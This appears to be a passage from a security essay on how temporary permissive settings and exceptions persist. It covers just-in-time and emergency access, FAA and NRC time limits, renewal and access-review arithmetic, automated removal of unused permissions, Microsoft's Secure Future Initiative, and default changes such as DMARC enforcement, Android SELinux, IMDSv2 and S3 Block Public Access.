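An exception can end without automatic expiry if enough people are watching. On 5 May 2026, a signing fault at DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, caused lookups of .de names to fail on resolvers that check signatures. Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, had no built-in negative trust anchor, so it used a general override rule to skip the check for .de, according to a passage from its *When DNSSEC goes wrong* quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — When DNSSEC goes wrong* (2026). The specification's expiry requirement does not cover such a rule. Pingoru's *Cloudflare incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that Cloudflare announced the exception at 22:37 UTC and its removal at 12:40 the next day. Quad9's *DE ccTLD Issue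 Identified* (2026) records that Quad9, another resolver operator, added negative trust anchors and then removed them. But both operators were responding to a public incident, and automatic expiry matters most for exceptions that nobody is watching.

### Just-in-time access

Standing access is access that a person keeps even when they are not using it. Just-in-time access replaces it with short grants on request. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes a process in which someone requests access for a set period, the company checks the need, and the system grants access for that period only. During that time, staff can monitor what the person does and withdraw the access early.

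Segment built a system of this kind after finding that its employees had not used 60% of their privileged access in the previous 30 days. Until then, one engineering manager had approved every request, and access lasted until the employee left the company. Engineers now request access by giving the application, the duration, the reason and one or more approvers, chosen from a list of people who work closely with that application. Nobody can approve their own request. After approval, the system adds the engineer to the right group in Segment's sign-in service, and a daily job removes anyone whose time has run out.

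Razavi's *Just-in-Time Access for AWS at Rippling* describes a more precise mechanism at the company, which makes software for managing employees. Each team keeps a file of rules that states who may request which permissions, who may approve them and how long they may last. When access begins, the system schedules its removal for the exact minute it expires, whereas a daily removal job can let a one-day grant last almost two days. Afterwards, a language model summarises what the person did and compares it with the reason they gave. This comparison is much more informative if the reason was specific.

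Li reports that the number of people with privileged access at Segment fell by 90%. This is one company's account of its own product, without a comparison group, but the result is plausible because the system removes expired access automatically. Someone who steals an engineer's password will now often get an account without privileged access, and would have to persuade a colleague to approve it. Li doesn't say whether fewer people can get privileged access when they request it.

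Li also claims that no "long-lived access" to Segment's privileged cloud roles remains, but Segment does offer access that renews each time someone uses it, except for its more sensitive roles. This spares people from repeatedly requesting access to tools they use every day. But it would have preserved the old migration role in the earlier example, because other programs still used it.

ramimac.me lists just-in-time systems at 22 companies between 2015 and 2025. One is OpenAI, which states in OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* that grants to sensitive resources expire and that access to storage holding its models needs several approvals. The list shows that the method is practical in many places, but a company that tried it and gave up would be less likely to write about it. Temporal, a software company on the list, points out another benefit. If nobody has access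 most of the time, security staff have less routine activity to sort through when they look for an intruder.

Waiting for approval slows people down. Rippling handles more than 500 requests a month across 80 teams, or about six per team. If each request took ten minutes of people's time, the company would spend about 83 hours a month on them. That is modest for 80 teams on average, but the worst case is a system failing at night when every approver is asleep.

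### Emergency access

Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets people in before anyone reviews the request. In medicine, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a clinician overrides the normal control and must give a justification, the system logs the event, and someone reviews it afterwards. Typing the justification delays the clinician by only a few seconds, and most of the work comes later, in the review.

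The review work can become unmanageable. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Reviewing those 50,000 records once, at five minutes each, would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

For *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined a hospital's access logs and concluded that staff used the exception mechanism too often and too widely for its uses to count as exceptions. Each override may end within minutes, but because staff use overrides so often, the hospital's access control is permanently looser than its written rules suggest. A sensible remedy is to add the most common legitimate uses to staff members' normal access, so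 that few enough overrides remain for someone to review.

Cloudflare had the opposite problem, too little emergency access. Its staff reach its systems through its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock out the people trying to repair it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that the company's emergency routes had served only a handful of people and offered few tools. Engineers built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. An emergency route must not depend on the system whose failure it covers, and a drill is a good way to check this. But each new route also gives attackers another way in, so the company has to monitor it between emergencies.

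### Time limits in aviation and nuclear power

An aircraft normally has to have all its installed equipment working before it can legally take off. A minimum equipment list is an airline's approved list of items that may be broken for a limited time, such as a landing light on an aircraft that won't fly at night. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each list. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes four categories of item, with these limits:

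| Category | Days allowed for repair | Can the airline extend this itself? | Longest time without asking the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | No | The item's own limit |
| B | 3 | Once | 6 days |
| C | 10 | Once | 20 days |
| D | 120 | No | 120 days |

The time limit starts the day after someone records the fault. An airline that extends the limit should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and it needs the FAA's agreement to extend it again. If an airline abuses the right to extend limits, the FAA can withdraw that right.

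These limits work mainly because missing one grounds the aircraft. The pilot and the airline's flight dispatcher share responsibility for keeping an unfit aircraft on the ground, so the decision doesn't rest with the maintenance team that missed the deadline. A grounded aircraft also costs the airline money, which gives managers a reason to find the spare part. In most software companies, a team that misses an exception's end date keeps the access.

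An FAA board, rather than the mechanic who finds the fault, sets the repair deadlines in a master list for each type of aircraft. An airline may set stricter limits but not looser ones. A software company could similarly fix a maximum duration for each kind of exception, as Rippling does in its rule files, so that someone dealing with a failed download couldn't choose an expiry date in 2051.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a time limit to decide how much review a change needs. Its inspector guidance, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, covers temporary alterations to a plant. If an alteration supports maintenance, the plant's staff normally need only assess its risk under the maintenance rules. If it does not, or if they expect it to stay for more than 90 days with the reactor at power, they must also do a fuller safety evaluation. They determine, for example,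 whether the alteration would increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally. If so, the plant needs the NRC's approval first. Otherwise, it keeps a written evaluation and includes a summary in a report to the NRC at least every 24 months.

The 90-day limit stops a plant from avoiding the fuller review by calling a lasting change temporary, but an alteration that passes that review can stay. The rule's weakness is that it depends on engineers' forecasts of when they will finish, which are often too optimistic. A software company that copied the rule could quickly approve a two-week exception, but treat anything longer as a lasting risk that a manager must accept in writing. It should also start the fuller review automatically if an exception is still in place on the fifteenth day, regardless of the forecast.

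Nuclear plants also face a stricter limit, because their operating licences require them to shut down if certain equipment is out of service for too long (NRC, 1997). The NRC, as an outside regulator, also inspects temporary changes and has a separate procedure for doing so (NRC, 2001).

Exceptions can be dangerous in combination even when each has its own time limit. In 1997 the NRC noted that, when writing its rules, it had not anticipated plants doing extensive maintenance at power with several components out of service at once. The FAA similarly warns airlines to consider how several broken items might affect one another. A company that approves each software exception separately can overlook the same kind of risk, so approvers should be able to see which other exceptions are in force on the same system.

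### Renewal without thought

An expiry date forces someone to make a decision, but they may just click "renew". Even regulators extend their own temporary measures. According to the FAA's *N 8900.625*, the agency issued an interim policy in April 2018 for equipment that airlines had added to aircraft without an evaluation for the minimum equipment list. The FAA extended the policy more than once, keeping it in force until November 2019. There may have been good reasons, since a permanent solution takes time, but an airline gets only one extension before it has to ask permission.

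The effect of renewals is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a company grants exceptions for a quarter at a time and renews a share p of those that come due. Every exception lasts for its first quarter, a share p lasts for a second, p² for a third, and so on. The mean life in quarters is therefore:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

If the company allows only one renewal, the sum stops after two terms and the mean is 1 + p.

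| Share renewed each quarter | Mean life | Still in force after a year | Mean life with one renewal at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 quarters | 6% | 1.5 quarters |
| 80% | 5 quarters | 41% | 1.8 quarters |
| 90% | 10 quarters | 66% | 1.9 quarters |
| 95% | 20 quarters | 81% | 1.95 quarters |

At a 90% renewal rate, a three-month exception lasts two and a half years on average. If the company grants 100 new exceptions a quarter, it will eventually have 1,000 in force, compared with 200 at a 50% rate. Small changes in the renewal rate matter most when it is already high, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the average duration to five years.

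Shorter terms help only if people don't renew more readily. With monthly terms and the same 90% renewal rate, an exception's mean life falls from 30 months to 10. But people who decide three times as often may pay less attention each time. If the renewal rate rises to about 97%, the mean life is back to 30 months.

A company using the formula should measure p across all the exceptions that come due, including old ones. Suppose that half of new exceptions have a 50% chance of renewal each quarter and the other half have a 90% chance. Among new exceptions, 70% will be renewed the first time, and the formula then gives a mean life of 3.3 quarters. The true mean is 6 quarters, because the second group lasts much longer. Once the mix of old and new exceptions is stable, about 83% of those that come due will be renewed, and the formula gives the correct mean.

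Limiting renewals to one, as the FAA does for categories B and C, keeps the mean below two quarters even if people approve renewals carelessly. The limit fails if an engineer can let an exception lapse and request the same access the next day as a new one, so the register needs to link the two. Work that will take longer than two quarters should go to a more senior approver, who can decide whether the company is really accepting a lasting risk.

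### When expiry causes an outage

For expiry to work, an exception has to close when nobody responds to the reminders, and sometimes this will break something. If 1,000 exceptions expire in a year and 2% of the closures cause an outage, that is about 20 outages a year. After the first few, managers may well abolish automatic expiry.

Microsoft did something similar when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after the 2021 outage. Ebersman and colleagues feared that internet providers might react the same way, switching off signature checking for every domain when customers complained that one had failed. A negative trust anchor lets a provider respond to those complaints by switching off checking for only the failed domain.

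A company can prepare a similar step for its own expiry dates. If an exception's expiry breaks something, the person on duty could restore that exception for 24 hours, with a log entry and a message to its owner, while all other expiry dates stay in force. The restored exception should then expire automatically so that it doesn't become another temporary setting that nobody ends.

The company can also make such outages rarer and shorter. It can schedule closures for weekday mornings, when the people who understand the system are at work. It should send the warning to the owner and to everyone whose programs used the permission in the past few months. In the earlier example, the access log would have listed the analyst whose sales report depended on the "migration" role.

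## Removing permissions that have accumulated

Setting end dates on new exceptions does not remove the permissions that a company granted years ago without end dates. To remove those, the company can ask people whether anyone still needs each permission, or it can check the logs and withdraw any that nobody has used. A log check can miss a permission that a forgotten program still uses every night, even though a manager may know that the project is over. Asking people can miss a permission that has been idle for a year, because successive managers may have kept approving it.

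### Asking people to review access

In an access review, a manager or system owner receives a list of what each user can access, and confirms or withdraws each permission. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed IT professionals about these reviews. They found that reviews were difficult because of their scale, technical complexity and frequency, and because of human error and exceptional cases. Their model of reviewing implies that reviewers need to know who the users are, what their jobs involve, what access they have and how the access policy has changed over time. Reviewers who receive only a list of names and permissions have to find out most of this themselves.

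The number of rights alone may be too large for even a conscientious manager to review properly. A manager with 12 staff who hold 50 rights each has 600 decisions to make, which would take five hours at 30 seconds each. A manager who returns the list after ten minutes has spent an average of one second on each right and has probably approved the list without reading it.

The reviewer also has a reason to approve, since nobody complains about excess access. *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) describes how people who decide on access changes are put on the spot and lean towards business or security depending on their perspective and circumstances. A manager whose boss cares about the team's output will presumably lean towards business.

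There is little good evidence on how often reviewers approve everything. Approval rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. A manager who approves 98% of rights may have done perfect work if 2% were unnecessary, but if 30% were, the manager missed at least 28 of every 30 unnecessary rights. A better test is to add a few fictitious entries to each review list, such as a right for someone who left the team last year, and count how many of them the reviewers withdraw.

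The result of that test largely determines how long an unnecessary right survives. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) gives 180 days as the interval between access reviews for the company's engineering systems. Suppose that reviewers withdraw an unnecessary right with probability d each time they see it. The right waits 90 days on average for its first review and another 180 days for every review that misses it, so its mean life after it stops being useful is:

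90 + 180 × (1/d − 1) days

The mean is 270 days if reviewers catch half of the unnecessary rights each time, and 1,710 days, or nearly five years, if they catch one in ten. The true mean is probably longer, because the formula assumes each review is independent of the last, and a reviewer who sees that a right passed last time may assume it is still justified.

Better displays can make reviewing quicker. Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap to show reviewers the information they need, and compared it with two existing ways of reviewing. According to LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a summary by their research group, AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in most scenarios. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a study with 41 graduate students and software engineers, designed to test whether generated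 summaries help people audit cloud policies more accurately and quickly than the raw text does. The participants rated their own AWS experience at about three out of five, and many line managers have less. Managers would also still need to find out whether a colleague's project has ended, because a policy summary doesn't include that information.

A review can still remove many rights when a company treats it as a serious project, as the investment bank did when it cut 30% to 50% of most employees' active rights. The effect of a routine review depends heavily on whether rights that nobody has reviewed by the deadline stay or lapse. If they stay, a manager who doesn't respond has the same effect as one who approves everything. If they lapse, some people will lose access they need, and the company must be able to restore it quickly.

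### Removing what nobody uses

Netflix decided not to rely on reviewers. Travis McPeak, a security engineer there, argued in a 2018 talk that developers have an incentive to ship features, so they write wildcards into their policies if they write policies at all. Security staff who check those policies by hand cannot keep up, and a central gatekeeper slows everyone down. Netflix's alternative was Repokid, an open-source program that removes unused permissions from AWS roles without asking the developers to do anything. It works in six steps:

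1. Netflix gives each new application a standard base set of permissions.
2. A companion program, Aardvark, collects data from Access Advisor, an AWS feature that reports when each role last used each AWS service.
3. Repokid reads each role's current policies and stores a record of the role in a database.
4. It sets aside the roles that the company has chosen to exclude.
5. It rewrites the policies of the remaining roles, leaving out the services that each role has not used.
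6. If it detects that an application has failed as a result, it puts the permissions back.

tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes the first and last steps, Netflix's *Repokid* documents the use of Aardvark and the database, and Starlog, a site that explains software projects, sets out the order of the middle steps. As tl;dr sec points out, an application that nobody uses any more ends up with no permissions at all. This happens even if its developers have left and everyone else has forgotten it. Under most other arrangements, a permission stays until somebody makes the effort to remove it. Under Repokid it goes unless the application uses it or somebody has excluded the role.

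This method can leave unneeded permissions in place. Repokid's documentation describes removing access to whole services, so an application that reads one stored file a day counts as using the storage service and could keep permission to delete every file. Repokid also removes permissions only from inline policies, which belong to a single role, so a ready-made policy shared by many roles would stay. Usage records also don't show whether a use is legitimate, so the old migration role in the earlier example would remain here too.

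Newer tools work at a finer level than whole services. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, a paper from Amazon, presents a technique for rewriting AWS policies on the assumption that they should allow only the permissions observed in use. AWS also offers a tool that writes a policy from a program's activity logs. But Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warned that AWS left many actions unlogged, so a policy built from the logs might omit a permission the program needed. AWS may have closed some of these gaps since 2021. Removing only whole services, as Repokid does, leaves more unused permissions in place but makes this mistake less likely.

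Microsoft applies the same idea to applications registered in Entra ID. Applications need tokens to gain access, so one that hasn't been involved in any token requests for a long time is probably idle. Microsoft's *Recommendation remove unused apps* describes a check for applications with no such requests in the past 90 days. The check exempts applications less than 90 days old, which may not have started work yet, and several kinds that don't need tokens.

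### How long to watch before removing

Checking the last 90 days of activity works for permissions that programs use every week, but it misses most rare uses. SlashID criticises the built-in tools from AWS and Google for looking back only 90 days, because an identity can then lose permissions it uses sporadically. SlashID sells a competing product, but its criticism is sound, since a 90-day window will usually miss a permission used once a year.

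Suppose that somebody needs a permission once a year on average, at random times. The chance that no use falls within a window of t days is e^(−t/365), where e is about 2.718. For 90 days this is about 78%, and even for a full year it is about 37%. The same calculation for other rates gives these chances that a permission still in use will look unused:

| Average use | 90 days of logs | One year of logs | Three years of logs |
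|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Once a quarter | 37% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| Once a year | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| Once in five years | 95% | 82% | 55% |

Disaster-recovery rights belong near the bottom of the table. An engineer may need permission to rebuild a database from backups only once in five years, so even three years of logs would probably not show its use. No practical window is long enough, and a three-year window would also leave every abandoned permission open for three years. A company should instead list its recovery rights and exclude them from automatic removal. It can also have staff rehearse the recovery every two months, which ensures that 90 days of logs always include a use of the permission and confirms that the permission works.

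Permissions used only at year-end are easier to assess because their use follows the calendar, so the formula for random use doesn't apply. If an accounts program needs a permission on one day each December, a check of the previous 90 days of logs will miss that use on about three-quarters of the days in the year. A full year of logs will include it if the date stays the same, but accounts sometimes close a few days late, so 13 months is a safer window than 12.

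### Why quick restoration matters more than a longer window

Suppose a company has 1,000 permissions that may be unused. In fact 900 are unused, and someone needs each of the other 100 at random times, once a year on average. If the company removed every permission that didn't appear in 90 days of logs, it would remove all 900 unused ones and about 78 that people still need. Someone would need about 49 of those 78 during the next year. With a full year of logs, the company would remove about 37 needed permissions, and someone would need about 23 of them during the next year. The longer window roughly halves the interruptions, but it leaves the 900 unused permissions open for nine more months.

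Suppose it takes two days to restore a permission. The interruptions then add up to 98 days of delay a year with the short window and 46 with the long one. If the company can restore a permission in five minutes, the delay with the short window falls to about four hours a year. Restoring permissions faster saves far more time than lengthening the window, and it lets the company use the short window to remove dead permissions sooner.

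Some current tools allow less time to reverse a deletion than this requires. Deleting an application from Entra ID also removes its permissions, secrets and connections to other systems, and o365reports, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, notes that administrators can restore it for only 30 days. An application that runs once a year, on 31 December, will have been idle for 90 days by the end of March. If an administrator deletes it on 1 April, it can be restored only until around 1 May, eight months before anyone notices that it has gone. o365reports recommends blocking access to the application first, which stops it working but keeps its settings. An administrator who blocks it in April and waits until the following February to delete it will know by then whether the year-end accounts depended on it.

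Quick restoration doesn't help when the first refusal does permanent damage. In the earlier example of code that saves a crash report only after an unusual failure, engineers could restore the permission within minutes but would still have lost the report. Quick restoration also fails if the tool that performs it depends on the system that has broken down. Permissions of both kinds belong on the exclusion list with the recovery rights. For other permissions, the tool should restore only what it removed from the same role and record who asked, because an intruder could also use a five-minute restoration.

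### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

The largest removal effort with published figures is Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that began in November 2023. Microsoft expanded it in May 2024, and *Security above all else* cites the Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard breaches as reasons. Much of what Microsoft removed was unused applications and inactive tenants. A tenant is an organisation's separate area within Entra ID, with its own users and applications. Microsoft employees had created many of these tenants for tests and experiments.

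| Progress report | Unused applications removed | Tenants removed | Staff on security, as full-time engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1.4 million | No headline figure | No headline figure |
| November 2025 | A further 83,000 | A further 560,000 | 35,000 |
| April 2025 | No headline figure | 6.3 million in total, 550,000 of them since September | 34,000 |
| September 2024 | 730,000 | 5.75 million | 34,000 |

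In July 2026, Microsoft also reported that it had revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources. The application and tenant figures for November 2025 come from Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. The staff figures cover all of the initiative's security work, including patching and threat detection, so they are a poor measure of the work needed for removal alone.

Unused applications were easier to deal with than the many Microsoft 365 applications that used their broad access every day. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) describes services that could read customers' content while impersonating any user, without proof that the user was involved. A search of usage logs for unused permissions would not have found this access. Microsoft reviewed how its applications connected to one another, retired the old sign-in protocols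 that allowed such access, and in many cases redesigned the systems. An application that needs files from certain sites now gets permission for only those sites. More than 200 engineers dealt with more than 1,000 cases. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that its programme for reducing high privileges was 78% complete.

The initiative has also created permissive settings that somebody will have to end. Microsoft is placing many of its cloud resources behind a new network barrier, which starts in a learning mode that records the traffic it would block. Starting this way is sensible for the same reasons as any report-only trial. In November 2025, more than 1.1 million resources were in learning mode and about 500,000 were in enforced mode. By July 2026, Microsoft described network isolation as "scaling across 1 million resources", a phrase that doesn't specify how many of them had moved to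 enforcement.

### Whether the backlog grew back

Some of the problems that Microsoft fixed later returned. In *Building security that lasts*, Russinovich, writing as the executive responsible for the security of Azure and Microsoft's operating systems, recounts that teams met their early targets, but misconfigurations and legacy problems then began to reappear in new projects. Some fixes had no clear owner, and staff moved on once they had delivered them. One fix was meant to stop people signing in to tenants where they had no account, but the problem kept returning until Microsoft dealt with ownership and enforcement.

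Russinovich doesn't say whether unused applications and tenants also built up again, and the published totals can't show whether they did, because they count removals but not additions to the backlog. If the 1.4 million applications in the July 2026 report are a running total, Microsoft removed about 590,000 in the eight months after the November report, seven times the number in that report. It may have searched more tenants or adopted a stricter definition of "unused", or more applications may have fallen out of use. If there were 700,000 unused applications in November, removing 590,000 would leave 110,000 if no others fell out of use, but 700,000 if another 590,000 did.

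The tenant figures have the same weakness. After the first 5.75 million, two successive reports each added more than half a million. These could be old tenants that took longer to find, or new ones that kept being abandoned. Newly abandoned tenants would be more worrying, because Microsoft had introduced strict time limits for new test tenants by September 2024.

The initiative's ratings of its own progress have risen slowly. In April 2025, Microsoft rated 16 of its 28 objectives as having made significant progress or better. The number was 17 in Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and 18 in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), which was the first to list any objectives (three) as having reached their target. Microsoft reasonably warned in 2024 that it might never reach 100% on many of its standards, because the amount of work changes along the way. For the same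 reason, a count of completed work is a poor measure of how much remains.

Each report would answer the question if it also gave the number of unused applications and tenants on a given date, under a definition that stays the same, and the number of applications and tenants created since the clean-up that are already unused. Microsoft probably has figures like these. Russinovich lists the measures it uses internally, including how often systems drift from a known good state and how quickly fixes are undone, but gives no values. His evidence that the newer fixes last is that multifactor authentication and the removal of old protocols had stayed in place "for months" by February 2025. Those controls are separate from the removal of unused applications, and a few months is a short test for a problem that took years to build up. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* says that preventing such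 risks from reappearing is harder than clearing them.

### What made removal possible after years without it

Microsoft removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million unused tenants within about ten months of starting the initiative. That speed suggests that the main obstacle had been low priority rather than technical difficulty.

Its priority rose after two serious breaches and a critical government report embarrassed Microsoft. The chief executive made security the top priority in May 2024, and the company tied part of senior leaders' pay to security performance. The leaders began reviewing progress weekly, and the board received quarterly updates. Because of the breaches, Microsoft's executives were already convinced of the need to get rid of old systems. Practical 365's *Practical protection learning from Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* describes convincing executives as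 the first step in a process that often takes a long time.

For ordinary engineers, the change came through performance reviews. When security counts in every employee's review, an engineer who removes an old permission can get credit for it, as well as blame if something breaks. But reviews only began to include security in the financial year that started in July 2024, less than three months before the September report, so they probably explain little of the first large clean-up. The pressure on senior leaders and the assignment of staff are more likely explanations. Russinovich credits executive pay with measurable improvements in keeping passwords and keys out of code, but so much changed at once that nobody can isolate the effect of any one change.

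Few companies could assign 34,000 engineers to security, but Netflix's method doesn't require that many because the program does the routine work and people handle the exclusions and failures. Both companies also had to know what they owned. Microsoft built inventories of its tenants and applications and recorded who was responsible for them. By April 2025, it was automatically managing the life cycle of every Entra ID application in its production environment.

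One team at Microsoft found a way to phase out pinned certificates without waiting for every application that used them to be ready. An application that pins a certificate accepts only that certificate as proof of identity, which makes a compromised certificate hard to replace. The team changed the code to refuse pinned certificates from new applications and put existing applications on a temporary list of exceptions, removing each service once it had moved to the new method. The list is itself a temporary permissive setting and will remain until the last service has moved, but it can only get shorter because no new application can join it.

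## Changing the default or setting a deadline for everyone

A supplier or a regulator can tighten settings for thousands of organisations at once, much as one team at Microsoft did with pinned certificates inside a single company. It can change the default for new systems or set a deadline for tightening old ones. Four such changes, to email, Android phones and two Amazon services, are natural experiments. Outsiders can compare what people did before and after the change, or with and without a deadline, although none of the four has a clean control group.

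### Email domains that stay in report-only mode

Anyone can send an email that appears to come from somebody else's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. DMARC is a public record in which a domain's owner tells receiving mail servers what to do with messages that fail checks on their origin. The owner can request that the server take no action ("none"), send the message to the junk folder ("quarantine"), or refuse it ("reject"). The owner can also give an address for reports of failures.

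DMARC's "none" policy is a report-only mode. It is a sensible starting point because a domain's owner may not remember every payroll or invoicing service that sends mail in the domain's name, and the reports reveal those services. *BOD 18-01*, a directive from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, calls the policy "a temporary state on the path to higher levels of enforcement".

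Many domain owners start with a DMARC policy of "none" and never tighten it. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) found DMARC records for 458,467 of the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026. Only 46.9% of those domains applied quarantine or reject to all failing mail. About 91,000, a fifth of the domains with records, had the same minimal record, with a policy of "none" and no reporting address. Their owners receive no reports, so they can't learn anything from the trial period.

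*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) checked the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 51.2% of the valid records gave recipients no protection. Of the 19,625 domains that began with reports but no protection, at least 2,225 (11%) had moved to a policy that protects recipients eight months later. At that rate, half would take nearly four years to move, and the rest would probably be slower, since the most diligent owners tend to go first.

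Owners have made some progress without being forced. Länge and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which almost 75% of records were at "none". Berezin reports that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the July 2026 snapshot, but new records at "none" could have caused this without anyone loosening a policy.

### A one-year deadline for US federal agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, issued BOD 18-01 on 16 October 2017. Civilian agencies had 90 days to publish at least a policy of "none" with a reporting address, and one year to set the policy to "reject" on every domain. They had to send DHS regular progress reports, and DHS scanned their domains to check compliance.

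In that year, the share of federal domains at "reject" rose from under 10% to at least 74%, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). Fortra sells email security, and other estimates are a little lower. eWeek reports 62% from Proofpoint, another vendor. Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018) cites a DHS official for a rise from 8% to 67%. (It describes these as domains with DMARC installed, but both numbers are closer to Fortra's figures for "reject" than to its figures for any record, which were 18% and 85%.)

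The rise was large on any of these estimates, and popular domains in general had shown no sign of a similar rise. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) examined the million most popular domains in January and October 2017 and found 0.6% set to "reject" both times.

Later figures for the government are harder to compare. dmarcian's undated page *Understanding CISA BOD 25-01 DMARC Requirements for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace* reports that 62% of 713 US government domains were at "reject", 5% were at "none" and 14% had no record. The page is about a newer directive that repeats the "reject" requirement. dmarcian, which sells DMARC services, doesn't explain how it chose the domains, so this is weak evidence of a decline since 2018. Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, puts federal adherence at over 99%, which is too high to fit the other measurements.

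dmarcian criticised a further 14% of domains for poor practice. Even if all of those were also at "none", only 22% of the government domains with a record would be in report-only mode, compared with about half of popular domains in general.

The deadline alone doesn't explain these results, because DHS also offered training and outreach events, and agencies were legally bound to comply. A domain that sends no mail can go straight to "reject" without losing any, so the figures overstate the directive's effect if agencies own many such domains. A binding order may not be necessary. Mellafe reports that Dutch central government passed 95% DMARC coverage under a "comply or explain" rule, which lets a public body decline if it gives its reasons. But that figure may count any domain with a DMARC record, whatever its policy.

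A private-sector mandate produced a different result. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from anyone who sends their users 5,000 or more emails a day, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. These companies can reject non-compliant mail or send it to spam, a stronger sanction than anything in the federal directive, but they accept a policy of "none". Berezin found that the number of DMARC records jumped and that a very large share of domain owners did no more than the rule required. The two mandates suggest that most organisations will meet the requirements that are checked, but few will do more.

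### Android's move from logging to blocking

SELinux is a security system that limits what each program on a device may do, even a program with full administrator rights. Any action that its policy does not explicitly allow is a violation. In permissive mode SELinux only logs violations, and in enforcing mode it also blocks them.

Android first shipped with SELinux in permissive mode in version 4.3, in July 2013, and in enforcing mode in version 4.4, on 31 October 2013 (Smalley 2014). Version 4.4 enforced the rules on only four crucial kinds of process. Version 5.0 enforced them on every kind, more than 60 in all, according to the Android Open Source Project. Developers working on a new service could leave that one process in permissive mode while SELinux enforced its rules on the rest of the system, so they didn't have to delay enforcement everywhere to avoid breaking the new service.

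These numbers describe Android releases rather than phones in use, and a phone that never received version 5.0 gained nothing from it. Samsung did change existing phones when its October 2013 update switched the Galaxy S4, on sale since April, to enforcing mode. This was before Google released Android 4.4, so not all of the progress came from Google's schedule.

Enforcing mode protects a phone only if the policy is reasonably strict, but a manufacturer could write one that allows nearly everything. Google therefore lists permissions that no policy may grant. 8kSec, a security training company, explains that software checks the policy against this list when the manufacturer builds it and again in the compatibility tests for certification. The phone doesn't repeat this check, so an attacker who can alter its policy can add a forbidden permission. Google also tightened its own policy in Android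 6.0 and 7.0, after enforcement was complete.

Unlike DHS, the Android project wrote both the policy and much of the software that the policy restricted, so when a rule broke something, its developers could change either one.

### A safer metadata service that customers had to switch on

A virtual server rented from AWS can get information about itself, including temporary credentials for its role, from a local address called the instance metadata service. The first version of the service answers any simple request, including one that an attacker gets the server to send, as may have happened at Capital One. In 2019, AWS released a second version, IMDSv2, which requires extra information that is much harder for an attacker to supply this way. But a server is still exposed until its owner requires IMDSv2.

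Three years after IMDSv2's release, only 7% of servers required it, and Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that 95% of organisations using these servers had at least one that did not. The share of servers requiring it was 21% in 2023 and just under half in 2024, according to Datadog. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at one in two, with a lower share among older servers. All these figures describe Datadog's customers.

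In the early years, when adoption was slow, new servers accepted both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2 unless the customer chose otherwise. Datadog Security Labs describes an early step towards a safer default, a setting on machine images (the templates from which servers start) that makes every new server created from the image require IMDSv2 by default. Datadog noted in 2024 that Azure and Google Cloud, by contrast, enforced comparable protections by default.

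The 7% is good evidence that offering a safer option achieves little by itself, even when its absence has been linked to a famous breach. The later rise is harder to attribute because AWS had no single changeover date, and over the same period customers replaced old servers and security companies publicised the problem. Better defaults probably helped, but we cannot tell how much from these figures.

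### Blocking public access to new storage

AWS customers keep files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but a careless owner could make one public with a single setting (InfoQ, 2022). In 2018, AWS added Block Public Access, a separate switch that overrides such settings. AWS later turned the switch on by default for buckets created through its website, but not for those created by scripts and other tools.

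AWS (2022) announced in December that the block on public access would soon be on by default for all new buckets, however customers created them. AWS (2023) reported that the change began on 5 April 2023 and had reached every region by the end of that month. Customers can still make a bucket public, but they must turn off the block first.

This extra step also makes a public bucket easier to interpret. An auditor who finds one from before 2018 can't tell whether someone made it public by mistake or on purpose. For a bucket created after April 2023, someone must have removed the block, so the exposure is much less likely to be an accident, though it may still be a temporary setting that somebody forgot.

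The adoption figures are less impressive. Digitalisation World's *46% of organisations are using unmanaged users with long-lived credentials* reports Datadog's finding that a public access block covered 79% of buckets in 2024, up from 73% a year earlier, and attributes the increase to the new defaults. Both figures come from after the change, so they don't show what adoption was before it. Adoption was levelling off by 2025, according to Tafani-Dereeper.

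### New defaults leave old systems as they were

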